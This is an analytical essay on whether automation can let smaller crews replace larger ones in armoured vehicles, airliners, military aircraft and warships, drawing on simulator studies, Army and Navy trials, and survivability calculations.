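Including two kinds of three-person crew separates the effect of new equipment and procedures from the effect of removing a soldier. Suppose, with invented figures, that traditional crews of three find 60 per cent of targets, modified crews of three find 80 per cent, and crews of two find 65 per cent. Someone comparing only the traditional crews with the crews of two would conclude that the Army can remove a soldier and improve detection by five percentage points. The full comparison would show that the new equipment and procedures raised detection by 20 points and removing the soldier lowered it by 15. An army could still choose crews of two, but it would know about the 15-point loss.

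The plan covered what was missing in 1982. Crews would drive tactically, fire on gunnery ranges, and carry out exercises of increasing size, up to a full platoon. The researchers would record performance, survey the soldiers, and review each exercise with them. In a paper with the same title, Anderson, Bryant and colleagues (2024) describe the purpose as having a crew do more than before, or having a smaller crew do at least as well as the original one. The second aim is harder to meet, and only a comparison with the original crew can show whether the Army has met it.

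In 2020 Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new armoured vehicles, told Breaking Defense for its article *Two Men & A Bot* that two-soldier crews were getting round obstacles, watching for threats and engaging targets without being overwhelmed, both in simulation and in the field. The vehicles, then on trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, had a gunner and a driver but no separate commander.

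Coffman gave no scores in the interview and did not say how three soldiers had performed on the same tasks. A crew that is not overwhelmed can still miss targets that a third person would have seen, and may not realise it. The Fort Carson vehicles were also part of an experiment with robotic vehicles and carried the robots' operators in the passenger compartment, so crew size was not the only thing under test. Coffman's statement is evidence that two soldiers can carry out a mission in a modified Bradley. Judging whether they do it as well as three would require the kind of comparison that TARDEC had planned for Fort Stewart.

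### The virtual crew member

The Army was confident enough in these trials that its 2020 draft requirements for a vehicle to replace the Bradley, due to enter service in 2028, called for a two-soldier crew from the outset. Its earlier request to industry, in 2019, had not demanded a crew of two. Only General Dynamics delivered a prototype, with a crew of three that could drop to two as automation improved. The Army started again because no company could meet its other requirements, including those for weight and armour.

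General Dynamics had proposed removing the third soldier after the automation had been shown to work, whereas the Army now proposed designing the vehicle around two. Removing the third seat saves weight and space only if designers do it early. But if the automation then does not work well enough, there may be no room for another soldier. An extra soldier would also need a screen and controls to do much more than look out.

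Coffman's answer to the workload problem was a "virtual crewmember" that would share gunning, driving and commanding with the two soldiers. Contractors were less confident. One industry source expected decisions to overwhelm two people even with AI. Another called two soldiers a "high-risk requirement" but thought the Army could achieve it with enough time and money. Army analysts had also judged it high-risk years before, using their model.

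Both sides could be right about part of the problem, because automation can reduce the work in each task while increasing the number of decisions. Suppose an automated sight marks six possible targets a minute, and a soldier needs eight seconds to examine each one and decide what to do. The decisions take 48 seconds of every minute. If a better sight marks ten targets a minute, the decisions take 80 seconds, which is too much for one soldier. If a third soldier took half of them, each would have 40 seconds of work a minute and some time left to look for what the sight had missed.

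The Army could also reduce the number of decisions by having the software rank the targets and show only the most urgent. The soldiers would then depend on the ranking being right, and they would be unlikely to notice a civilian vehicle or a hidden gun that the software ranked low. To relieve a two-soldier crew without weakening its control, the software has to be reliable enough that the soldiers seldom need to check what it leaves out. A trial that measures only how busy the soldiers are would not show whether the software is that reliable.

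The anonymous contractors had an interest in an easier requirement, since a difficult one makes a vehicle riskier to build, and Coffman had an interest in the success of his programme. They disagreed about what technology would be able to do in the late 2020s, which tests with 2020 equipment could not fully resolve.

### The XM30 and the M1E3

The Bradley's planned replacement is now the XM30, and the Army still plans to give it a crew of two. The M1E3, the next version of the Abrams tank, has a crew of three instead of four, all seated in the hull. An automatic loader replaces the human loader in the M1E3, whereas the XM30's automation has to do much of the work of a commander or gunner.

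The older evidence is more favourable to the M1E3. The tankers preferred a crew of three in 1982, and the Army adopted that size after the 2003 analysis. It leaves one person to drive, one to shoot and one to command. Creed argues for keeping a fourth soldier mainly because of rest, repairs and casualties, not the workload of an engagement.

The infantry aboard the XM30 might help the crew keep watch, but only until they get out to fight on foot, which leaves two people in the vehicle, according to the Breaking Defense article on crews in 1940. The crew is likely to need the most help then, because it has to protect the soldiers outside as well as watch for threats to the vehicle. The two-soldier crews at Fort Carson also had other people aboard, so a trial of the XM30 should include long periods after the infantry have left.

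Putting the M1E3's whole crew in the hull changes how they see. Campbell and colleagues found that seven of eight three-person vehicles designed in 1975 or later had the commander in the turret, where he can put his head out and look around. The M1E3's crew, like any crew fighting with the hatches shut, has to rely much more on cameras. *A Perspective on GVSC Crewstation Development*, a paper on the Army's crew stations, explains that this makes a small crew's job harder because fewer people have to match the performance of a larger crew while viewing everything around the vehicle on a flat display in a cramped space.

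A planned crew size is a requirement, so it doesn't show that two soldiers are enough. Trials of the new vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas, could supply better evidence if soldiers do the same tasks in crews of two and crews of three, with some starting in the smaller crew and others in the larger. The researchers would need to plant targets that the automation misses and civilians it should not mark, and record how often each crew notices its mistakes. Soldiers' ratings of their own workload would help explain the results but could not replace them.

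Voice control, the subject of an October 2026 agreement, might also relieve a small crew. A gunner could ask for a different camera or change the radio frequency without taking a hand off the controls. The conflict values that Mitchell and Samms reproduce suggest this would help. Speaking while tracking something by hand scores only 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 1 means a person cannot do both at once.

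Two spoken tasks, however, score the full 1.0. A soldier who is reporting to headquarters has to stop before telling the vehicle to do something. In the best two-soldier arrangement from the Army's model, the person who shoots also handles the outside radio, so the soldier with the most use for voice commands would have the least opportunity to give them. If the automated sight swings towards a civilian truck five seconds before firing, while that soldier is mid-report, the soldier has to notice, break off, say "stop" and wait for the software to recognise the word over the vehicle's noise. A button under the thumb would be quicker and would work while the soldier is talking.

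## What is lost when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one?

Airliners already have much of the automation that armies hope will let two soldiers do the work of three. An autopilot flies most of a long flight, yet large airliners still carry at least two pilots. Researchers have tested what the second pilot adds by having pilots deal with equipment failures in simulators, both alone and with a colleague. Most studies of armoured vehicles have not made this kind of comparison.

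### How two pilots divide the work

On an airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft, usually through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, reads out checklists and usually talks to air traffic control. Both are qualified to fly, so they can swap roles. An airline that removes the second pilot therefore loses someone who shares the work, checks it and can take over if the other pilot falls ill.

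*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* (Matessa, Strybel and colleagues) describes a lone airline pilot who gets help from onboard automation, ground staff, or both. The table shows how the duties might move, and the gaps that Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) identified for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

| Duty | What could replace the second pilot | Remaining gap |
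|---|---|---|
| Talking to controllers | Text messages in place of some speech | The lone pilot still has to read and answer them |
| Handling a failure | Software that prompts each step, advice from the ground | Asking for advice is itself work |
| Catching errors | Software that checks predictable actions | Nothing yet checks every decision, so pilots must check themselves |
| Noticing that a pilot is ill | Sensors, or visits from cabin crew | Both are slower or less accurate than a colleague |
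| Taking over | The autopilot, then a resting pilot if there is one | The resting pilot may be barely awake |

In combat aircraft, the two crew members often have different jobs. *A Method to Assess the Human Factors Characteristics* (Hicks and Durbin, 2013) reports eye-tracking results from simulators of US Army helicopters. In the AH-64D Apache, an attack helicopter, the pilot looked outside 75 per cent of the time, while the co-pilot looked at the displays inside 94 to 97 per cent of the time. Together, these add up to at least 169 per cent of one person's time. Automation would have to take over much of one job before a single person could do the other properly.

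### Six failures in a Boeing 737

NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested three crew arrangements in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Bailey, Kramer and colleagues published the overall results in 2017, and *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes them in detail. Eighteen pairs of pilots, each from a single airline, flew the simulator from Denver to Albuquerque with a live controller on the radio and storms along the route.

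In one arrangement, both pilots worked throughout. In another, called reduced-crew operations, one pilot rested behind a device that blocked out the cockpit's sights and sounds until the other called for help. In the third, a pilot flew alone. The researchers introduced six failures: false airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, a rudder control that moved to one side on its own, a broken generator drive shaft, and the loss of both generators. Some triggered no immediate warning, and some left the pilots without an autopilot.

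Two companion papers, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) and *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues), each give results for one failure. Six crews flew each failure in each arrangement.

| Result | Two pilots | One resting | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
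| Drive shaft: chose the right checklist first | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Drive shaft: ran the right checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Generators: diverted to the airport with the best weather | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Generators: ran off the runway after touchdown | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Generators: workload rating of the pilot flying, out of 100 | 64 | 65 | 74 |

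A pilot who follows the right checklist for the drive shaft disconnects the generator, which prevents further damage, possibly including an engine fire. One solo pilot was so busy flying, talking to controllers and dealing with electrical faults that he ran no checklist.

Losing both generators was harder. The pilot had to fly by hand in the dark, with a battery that might power the main instruments for only 30 minutes. All six lone pilots quickly turned back to Denver, where the cloud base was 500 feet, without looking into better weather nearby. Three of the two-pilot crews found Grand Junction, where the cloud base was 10,000 feet. One lone pilot also forgot to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots, compared with a normal approach speed of about 140.

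The lone pilots were in control in the sense that they had their hands on the controls and decided quickly, but they had less opportunity to understand their options before deciding. A second pilot can look for an airport while the first keeps the aircraft level, much as one person can study the pictures while a teammate steers a rescue robot.

Having two pilots did not solve every problem. After the generators failed, every crew except one, a lone pilot, lost cabin pressure, and none managed the loss properly. Recovering the pressure required knowledge of the system that none of the crews had, so having a second pilot did not help.

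### What happens when the resting pilot returns

Letting one pilot rest while the other flies might combine the savings of a lone pilot with the safety of two. In an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, crews with a resting pilot started their first electrical checklist after the drive shaft failed only about 20 seconds later than the other crews, not counting the two minutes that the experiment kept him away. They spent the extra time telling him what had happened.

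The loss of both generators caused longer-lasting problems. Those crews started the relevant checklist almost four minutes later than two-pilot crews. Their approaches and landings were also worse, even though both pilots had been working together for more than 20 minutes by then. Etherington and colleagues could not explain why, and six crews are too few to rule out chance.

Across all the failures, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than the other crews, but the ten-point difference in the generator failure alone was not statistically significant. Bailey and colleagues concluded that every crew had landed safely, although two aircraft ran off the runway before their pilots steered them back.

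The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, partly because only one person would be there if something did. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US union, cites the study as concluding that single-pilot operations pose an unacceptable risk in an emergency. The simulator results support only the narrower claim that removing a pilot from a cockpit designed for two makes failures harder to handle. The researchers added no new technology to the simulated 737-800, which lacks electronic checklists and warning displays that newer airliners have. The test resembles taking a soldier out of a Bradley without moving the controls, so a lone pilot might do better in a cockpit designed for one.

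### What the European study could not demonstrate

EASA's study considered two ways to use fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots are aboard, but one sleeps during the cruise while the other flies. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is aboard. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre asked whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Its evidence on extended minimum-crew operations came from earlier research, interviews, a large survey of pilots, and simulator experiments.

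Some of the results were encouraging. Pilots flying the cruise alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had recently been resting. But the experiment had few participants, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

Other findings were less favourable:

- **Fatigue:** Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the stretch with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
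- **Waking up:** Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last for up to 35 minutes. Pilots found it hard to obey a rule that kept them out of decisions while they recovered, particularly in an emergency.
- **Checking:** One pilot chose an unsuitable airport during a medical emergency. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot came back.

A long, quiet cruise can make the pilot at the controls drowsy while the replacement is asleep. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. Rutten and colleagues doubted that a sleeping pilot could wake, understand the danger and put on a mask within 15 seconds.

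Researchers concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. This does not rule out the possibility that it could be. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study could not assess how well those systems would work. Manufacturers therefore need to show that their replacement for the second pilot works before airlines remove that pilot.

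EASA has paused its work on single-pilot flying and wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025). *Single-pilot airline operations*, published by Cambridge University Press, reports that most major aircraft manufacturers are working on single-pilot aircraft. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

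Pilots' unions welcomed the result. FLYER magazine reported that the European Cockpit Association regarded the idea as stalled for now. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) went further and questioned whether anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The European study does not resolve that question, because it assessed only what was available by 2025. A trial of a finished cockpit would be more persuasive than forecasts from either unions or manufacturers, since unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft.

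### How reliable must an automatic takeover be?

If a lone pilot collapses, automation has to take over. The accident rate from this cause is

*C* = *r* × *f*,

where *r* is how often the pilot becomes incapacitated and *f* is the share of takeovers that fail. This assumes that every failed takeover causes a crash.

If a lone pilot becomes incapacitated once per million flight hours and the regulator tolerates one catastrophe per billion flight hours, *f* can be at most 0.000000001 ÷ 0.000001 = 0.001, or one failure in a thousand takeovers.

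The assumed rate is close to a published one. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. They do not give a unit, so reading this as a rate per flight hour is an assumption. The figure is also approximate, and a true rate of three per million would reduce the permitted failures to one in 3,000.

Milder incapacitation is probably much more common. In the European survey, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other cause of incapacitation or impairment. If a lone pilot needed rescuing once every 10,000 hours for all causes combined, automation could fail at most once in 100,000 takeovers. But a drowsy pilot does not always need rescuing, because the autopilot can keep the aircraft flying until something else goes wrong.

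A takeover also has three stages, in which the system must detect the problem, keep the aircraft safe, and then either land or hand control to a rested pilot. If each stage independently fails once in a thousand attempts, the whole takeover fails about three times in a thousand, which is three times the limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one takeover in a thousand fails, engineers need about 3,000 test attempts in a row without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05.

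Detection may be the weakest stage. Rutten and colleagues cite an older simulation in which fellow crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise subtle incapacitation, averaging 90 seconds. If cabin crew instead checked on the pilot every 15 minutes and always noticed the problem, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. Sensors can monitor a pilot continuously, but Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation.

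Making a sensor more sensitive leads to false alarms. If a pilot collapses once per million hours, a sensor that raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours would raise 100 false alarms for every real collapse. If the system takes control automatically, it would override a healthy pilot 100 times for each time it rescued a sick one. Automatic ground-collision avoidance largely avoids this problem because it monitors the flight path rather than the pilot.

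### A tanker, a bomber and a helicopter

In October 2022, the US Air Force tried flying a KC-46 tanker with one pilot and a boom operator, who guides the refuelling boom into the other aircraft, instead of the usual two pilots and boom operator. The boom operator sat beside the pilot except when refuelling, and an instructor pilot was aboard as a safety observer. The flight showed that a crew of two could complete a planned mission. It did not test an emergency with nobody available to step in, and the pilot had nobody in the next seat during refuelling, when both crew members were busy.

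The debate over the B-21 Raider, a new stealth bomber, was about which skills the second crew member should have. In a memo that became public in November 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, recommended a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist in sensors and weapons. The Aviationist's *B-21 Raider Plan Could See Second Pilot Replaced with WSO* (2025) reports his argument that the aircraft needed skills such as sensor management and replanning in combat as well as flying. The Air Force's acting vice chief of staff called the memo "pre-decisional", according to Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions*.

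The Department of the Air Force has since decided on two pilots for the B-21 bomber. It will send selected weapon systems officers and combat systems officers to pilot training so that B-21 crews keep their combat experience. TWZ's *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* notes that the older B-2 also has two pilots.

Under Bussiere's arrangement, a specialist could have shared the work and questioned a choice of target, but if the pilot collapsed, the specialist or automation would have had to bring the aircraft home. Two pilots, one of them also trained as a weapons specialist, can share the work, check each other and take over from each other, but this requires more training. The decision reflects the judgement of Air Force leaders, not a measurement of how much a second pilot adds.

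The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has worked on the takeover problem through its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS). ALIAS adds automation to existing aircraft so they can fly with fewer crew. In February 2022, a Black Hawk helicopter fitted with ALIAS flew for about 30 minutes with nobody aboard. In 2024, DARPA paid the manufacturer, Sikorsky, to install the system on a newer Black Hawk for further tests.

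An aircraft that can fly empty has the basic ability to save an incapacitated pilot. But a few planned flights are far fewer than the thousands of takeovers needed to establish a failure rate, and they do not test whether the system can tell when a pilot needs help. ALIAS could also relieve a healthy pilot of flying, leaving more attention for the mission, but flights with no one aboard cannot show whether the pilot would then make better decisions.

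### Which civil findings apply in combat?

The simulator findings about workload should apply to military pilots, who have the same human limits. A lone pilot who struggles to fly, talk and run a checklist after an electrical failure would struggle more while also tracking missiles or directing drones. Grogginess after waking could affect any bomber or tanker crew whose members sleep in turns. Losing a colleague's check may matter more in combat, where a mistaken decision can kill the wrong people as well as endanger the aircraft.

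Help from the ground is less dependable for military crews than for airline crews. An airline pilot can ask a controller for the nearest airport with good weather, but a bomber crew over hostile territory may have no safe airfield nearby. The crew may also have to keep radio silence, and an enemy can jam its link to the ground. If a ground team replaces the second pilot on a military aircraft, the remaining pilot could therefore lose the team's help when the aircraft comes under attack.

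The incapacitation calculation also applies to combat aircraft, but with different numbers. Combat pilots are often younger than the airline pilots in the published estimate, so sudden illness should be rarer, but enemy fire and hard turns can also incapacitate them. Suppose these dangers incapacitate a lone pilot once in 1,000 sorties, and an air force accepts losing one aircraft in 100,000 sorties because the automation failed to take over. The automation may then fail once in 100 takeovers. A military system could meet a looser standard than an airliner's and still be worth having, but only because the air force accepts more losses.

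The case for a second pilot also depends on who else is aboard. Suppose a combat aircraft with one pilot has a 1 per cent chance of being lost on a mission, a second pilot reduces this to 0.6 per cent, and nobody survives a loss. Adding the second pilot raises expected crew deaths per 1,000 missions from 10 to 12, because each loss now kills two people. The second pilot would reduce crew deaths only by cutting the loss rate by more than half. On an airliner with 200 passengers, one more pilot barely changes the number of people at risk, so even a small improvement in safety saves lives. An air force cannot use the airline calculation to justify a second pilot, but it may still want one to protect the aircraft, complete the mission or prevent a wrongful attack.

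## What happens to a small crew after damage or casualties?

A second pilot can make the loss of an aircraft less likely and still raise the expected number of deaths. Armoured vehicles and ships pose a similar problem, but they often survive a hit. The crew members who are still fit then have to fight on, repair the damage or get away.

Reducing the crew can both help and harm a tank's survivability, meaning its ability to avoid a hit, withstand one and keep working afterwards. *The Impact of the Human Dimension on a Three-Man-Crew Tank*, a 1994 monograph by US Army Major Tibbetts, explains why designers want fewer people. Without a loader, they can seat the crew low in the hull and put armour round a smaller space, which makes the tank harder to hit and allows thicker armour for the same weight. But if a round gets through, a smaller crew has fewer people to spare.

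### A model of crew losses

Suppose a hit gives each crew member an independent 20 per cent chance of incapacitation. A two-person crew then has a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of keeping both members fit. A three-person crew has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping at least two members fit, which combines the 51.2 per cent chance that nobody is incapacitated (0.8³) and the 38.4 per cent chance that exactly one person is (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

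| Crew | At least two fit | At least one fit | Expected casualties per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 64% | 96% | 0.4 |
| Three | 90% | 99.2% | 0.6 |
| Four | 97% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

A third crew member raises the chance of having at least two fit people by 26 percentage points, and a fourth raises it by only about 8 more. Each also adds 0.2 expected casualties.

A smaller vehicle can make up for having fewer spare crew if fewer rounds hit and penetrate it. After a penetrating hit, a crew of two has fewer than two fit people left 36 per cent of the time, and a crew of three about 10 per cent. To be equally likely to keep two people fit, the smaller vehicle would have to take penetrating hits only about 29 per cent as often. That is a large reduction to expect from a lower silhouette and thicker armour. However, the smaller crew would suffer fewer casualties even if both vehicles took the same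 number of these hits.

The model so far assumes that crew members are injured independently of each other. This is unrealistic for people sitting side by side, because a missile that fills the compartment with fire may disable everyone at once. In the next table, each person's total risk stays at 20 per cent, but some or all of it comes from a single event that disables the whole crew.

| Source of each person's 20% risk | Crew of two: both fit | Crew of three: at least two fit | Gain from the third person |
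|---|---|---|---|
| Separate injuries only | 64% | 90% | 26 points |
| 10% chance of losing everyone, plus separate injuries | 71% | 87% | 16 points |
| 20% chance of losing everyone | 80% | 80% | None |

In the last row, the crew members are either all unharmed or all out of action, so a third person adds a potential casualty but no reserve. In the middle row, the chance that at least one crew member stays fit cannot exceed 90 per cent, however large the crew.

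Extra crew members help more if they sit apart, but survivors may then be unable to reach the controls they need, as in the Bradley. The M1E3's three crew members all sit in the hull, which may make it easier for them to take over from one another but also makes them more likely to be killed or injured together.

Two fit crew members are also useful only if they can do the missing person's job. Tibbetts notes that an Abrams commander can fire the main gun without a gunner, though with more difficulty, and that crews practise this and are tested on it. He argued that two people in a three-man tank should be able to do about as well as three in a tank built for four, but that 1994 technology could not sustain this for long.

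### Repairs, guard duty and sleep

A tank crew spends most of a campaign doing things other than shooting. Tibbetts reviewed an Army list of the loader's duties to see which ones an autoloader or other new equipment would eliminate.

| Area | Loader's tasks | Examples of what the rest of the crew would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the loader's position | 9 | Guiding the tank on foot, helping to refuel it |
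| Firing the main gun | 4 | Checks before and after firing, misfires the autoloader cannot clear |
| Tactical work | 15 | Nine tasks that need at least two people |
| Security | 6 | All six, though technology could make four easier |

Reducing the crew to three eliminated no maintenance tasks. Three people needed 20 to 25 minutes to unpack, inspect and stow 40 rounds for the main gun, and the gunner's listed tasks included replacing a thrown track, which nobody can do alone. Creed, who argues for a crew of four, adds that someone has to stand guard while the others recover a damaged vehicle. He also points out that four-person crews often have only three members because of how the Army assigns soldiers. If that continues, some tanks designed for three will go to war with crews of two.

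The armour writer Richard Simpkin replied that the heaviest work comes with resupply, when other soldiers are there to help. Other writers expected accompanying infantry to take over guard duty. Relying on outside help makes sense for planned work. One maintenance team can serve many tanks, and Creed himself says good platoons join in when a crew has to replace a track.

Tibbetts answered that the Army had cut its support troops heavily over the previous decade, and that tank crews often did the repairs while a mechanic supervised. Infantry usually had their own sector to watch. Moving the work to other soldiers also saves no manpower overall. He cited a 1985 study that estimated that a three-man version of a light tank would cost $100 million more over twenty years than the four-man version.

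His case rests on task lists and an officer's experience, not on field trials of three-man crews. The Soviet Union had by then operated three-man tanks for more than twenty years, so armies can manage with them. The disagreement is about when help arrives. A maintenance team can change an engine overnight, but it may not reach a tank that has lost a track during a retreat.

Lack of sleep is harder for another unit to solve. Suppose the whole crew works together for eight hours a day and must keep either one or two people on guard for the other 16. The table shows how long each person has left for sleep, meals and everything else.

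| Crew | One on guard | Two on guard |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Three | 10 hours 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Two | 8 hours | None |

Tibbetts notes that two people on guard stay more alert than one. A crew of two cannot spare two people for guard duty, so nobody would notice if its only guard dozed off. A casualty moves a crew down one row of the table, as does a commander's temporary absence. Eight of the 14 tanks in a company carried a leader who was also responsible for other tanks and often left to collect orders or inspect positions. While the leader was away, a three-man crew had two people to do its maintenance, watch the radio and guard the tank.

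Armies distinguish continuous operations, in which soldiers get some sleep, from sustained operations, in which they get none. Tibbetts quotes research on people who did mental tasks without a break. Their logical reasoning fell to 57 per cent of its starting level after 24 hours and to 26 per cent after 48 hours. Their reaction-time scores fell to 76 and then 43 per cent. A crew in that state may still be able to drive and shoot but unfit to judge whether an automated sight has marked the right truck.

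Relief crews are the usual solution. The German army considered giving each two-person vehicle two crews that would take turns. This would require four soldiers per vehicle, as many as an Abrams carries, and the resting crew would need transport, food and protection. An enemy could attack the relief crews and leave the tanks with exhausted soldiers. The French army planned something similar for its Leclerc tank but settled for one spare crew per platoon.

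### How a ship's crew controls damage

Warships provide more direct evidence on whether automation can replace people after a hit, because the US Navy has run trials with real fires. After a missile strikes, the crew has to deal with several emergencies, roughly in this order:

1. Find out which compartments the explosion has opened up or set on fire.
2. Close valves around any break in the fire main, the pipe that feeds the hoses, so that the rest of the ship has water.
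3. Cool the walls, floors and ceilings around the fire, since heat passing through steel can ignite the next compartment.
4. Clear smoke from the passageways so that people can move and see.
5. Spray water into the burning compartments from next door or above, then go in and put the fire out.
6. Plug leaks, pump out water, and post someone to watch in case the fire restarts.

These steps overlap, and a delay in one affects the others. Fire can spread upwards in as little as ten minutes. Sajdak and Skahen's *Recoverability Effectiveness by In-situ Automation of Distributed System Designs* reports that a team member's breathing air lasts about 20 to 30 minutes. In 1998 trials, the first team used most of its air before anyone had isolated the broken fire main, and had to leave having done little to stop the fire from spreading.

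The Navy held those trials on the ex-USS Shadwell, a retired ship that it uses for full-scale fire tests. According to The Maritime Executive, it needed such a ship because 85 per cent of ships survived a hit in the Second World War, but six of the 16 ships hit by working weapons in the Falklands War were lost. *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report* (Williams, Farley and colleagues, 2003) compares the 1998 results with those from 2001, after engineers had added sensors, cameras, automatic valves, a water-mist system and software to run them.

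| Task | Navy's goal | 1998, mainly by hand | 2001, with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the damaged compartments | 9 min | 18 min | 4 seconds |
| Isolate the broken fire main | 9 min | 13 min 15 s | 1 min 22 s |
| Start cooling above and below the fire | 9 min | 19 min 23 s | 25 seconds |
| Put out the fires | 33 min | 62 min | 37 min |

Sajdak and Skahen give a longer time of over 20 minutes for the 1998 fire main repair, which would make the improvement even larger. The software saved the most time in finding damage and moving water. Firefighters still had to break into the burning compartments, and they missed the Navy's goal by about four minutes.

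The trials are weaker evidence on how many people a ship needs. A destroyer of the period assigned 105 people to damage control. The 1998 trials concluded that 70 could do as well with existing equipment if they were better organised. Williams and colleagues then proposed a team of 45, so more than half of the total cut did not depend on the new automation. They tested only about half of that team, 24 people, against one missile hit, and inferred that the whole team could handle two major incidents at once. The 1998 exercise had used 27 people, so the groups tested were similar in size, though the later one worked much faster against more extensive damage.

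### When damage removes the automation

Before one of the 2001 tests, the researchers secretly disabled the water mist in a sleeping compartment. When bedding there caught fire, the software sent a command to turn on the mist, but no water came out. The valve had no sensor to report the failure, and smoke blocked the camera's view. The temperature rose to nearly 300°C.

The report gives conflicting accounts of what the control room knew. In one passage, the staff were unaware of the failure several minutes into the fire. In another, the officer in charge had already guessed that the mist was not working and sent people to cool the passageway outside. In either case, he could protect the rest of the ship only because he had people to send. In an earlier test, a valve had stuck by accident, and water took 16 minutes to reach the same compartment.

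Other faults were less dangerous but also needed human attention. Electrical interference caused three false fire alarms. One of them set the mist system to fight a nonexistent fire, and it stayed on that setting until the officer checked a camera and changed it. The control software sometimes locked up, and radio trouble forced teams to repeat reports and orders.

A real missile might do far more harm to the control system. The researchers had to guess how an explosion would affect sensors outside the area it destroyed, and they called for tests with live weapons. The 2001 times come from a working system with some planned faults, so they cannot be taken as the times a crew would achieve after an attack.

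A common weakness of replacing people with machines is that the same hit can create extra work and cut the power, data cables or water pipes the machines need to do it. Suppose that automation does the work of 25 people alongside a damage-control team of 45. If a hit disables two-fifths of the automation, the work of ten people returns to the team, and each member has 22 per cent more to do. If the hit also incapacitates a fifth of the team, the remaining 36 people each have 53 per cent more to do than before the hit.

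By the same calculation, a survivor's workload rises more in a small vehicle. If two soldiers and a machine split three people's work equally, a hit that disables the machine and one soldier leaves the other soldier with all of it. In a manually operated vehicle with a crew of three, losing one soldier increases each survivor's work by half.

Manual backup works only if someone notices that the automation has stopped, can reach the hand control, knows how to use it and has time to do so. Williams and colleagues recommended valves that report their position and more realistic training. They also warned that the crew would need more people unless engineers automated the isolation of other damaged mechanical and electrical systems. Tibbetts expected a tank's autoloader to sit in a cramped, separate space, so a misfire it could not clear would take the crew more work than one in a hand-loaded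 gun.

The loss of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad shows how much backup depends on training. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway (2019), the ship had 137 people aboard, a mix of conscripts and permanent crew, when it collided with the tanker Sola TS in November 2018. Seven people were on the bridge, two of them trainees. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021) covers the events from then until tugs pushed the damaged ship towards the shore.

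According to Scott (2021), the inquiry concluded that the crew could have saved the ship with better training in damage control and a better knowledge of its stability. Mönch's *Report Makes No Recommendation For Builder Navantia* adds that the crew left without securing doors, hatches and other openings. The ship would not have sunk if they had closed these before evacuating. Closing a hatch needs no sophisticated equipment, but the crew have to know that it may still save the ship. The findings concern training, organisation and equipment, so they are poor evidence that ships need larger crews. A navy that cuts its crews has more reason to act on them, because each remaining sailor has to know more about the ship.

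### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy tried operating with a small crew at sea, although not under attack, on its Littoral Combat Ship. The Navy designed this fast, highly automated warship for a core crew of 40, plus other sailors to operate equipment for particular missions. It raised the core crew to 50 before the first ship, USS Freedom, left in 2013 for a ten-month deployment based in Singapore.

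Breaking Defense obtained an unpublished Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of the deployment. Even with the ten extra sailors and extensive help from contractors, the crew averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and engineers got less. The ship also had to return to Singapore every month for maintenance, which limited how far away it could operate. Contractors did much of the heavy work, which partly supports Simpkin's argument that other people can do it, but the ship had to stay close to them.

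The workload was heavy partly because the machines did not perform as planned. A Navy official said in MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* that some of the automation meant to save work on the first ship had not operated as expected, and that the Navy had fixed some of these problems on later ships. GAO (2014) found that mechanical problems kept Freedom in port longer than it was at sea and gave its small crew a heavy workload. Each ship's yearly cost was close to that of frigates and destroyers with larger crews, and might exceed it.

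Adding people was not simple either. The Navy fitted 20 more bunks, but the ship could take a core crew of no more than 50. A vehicle built with two seats would have even less room for extra crew.

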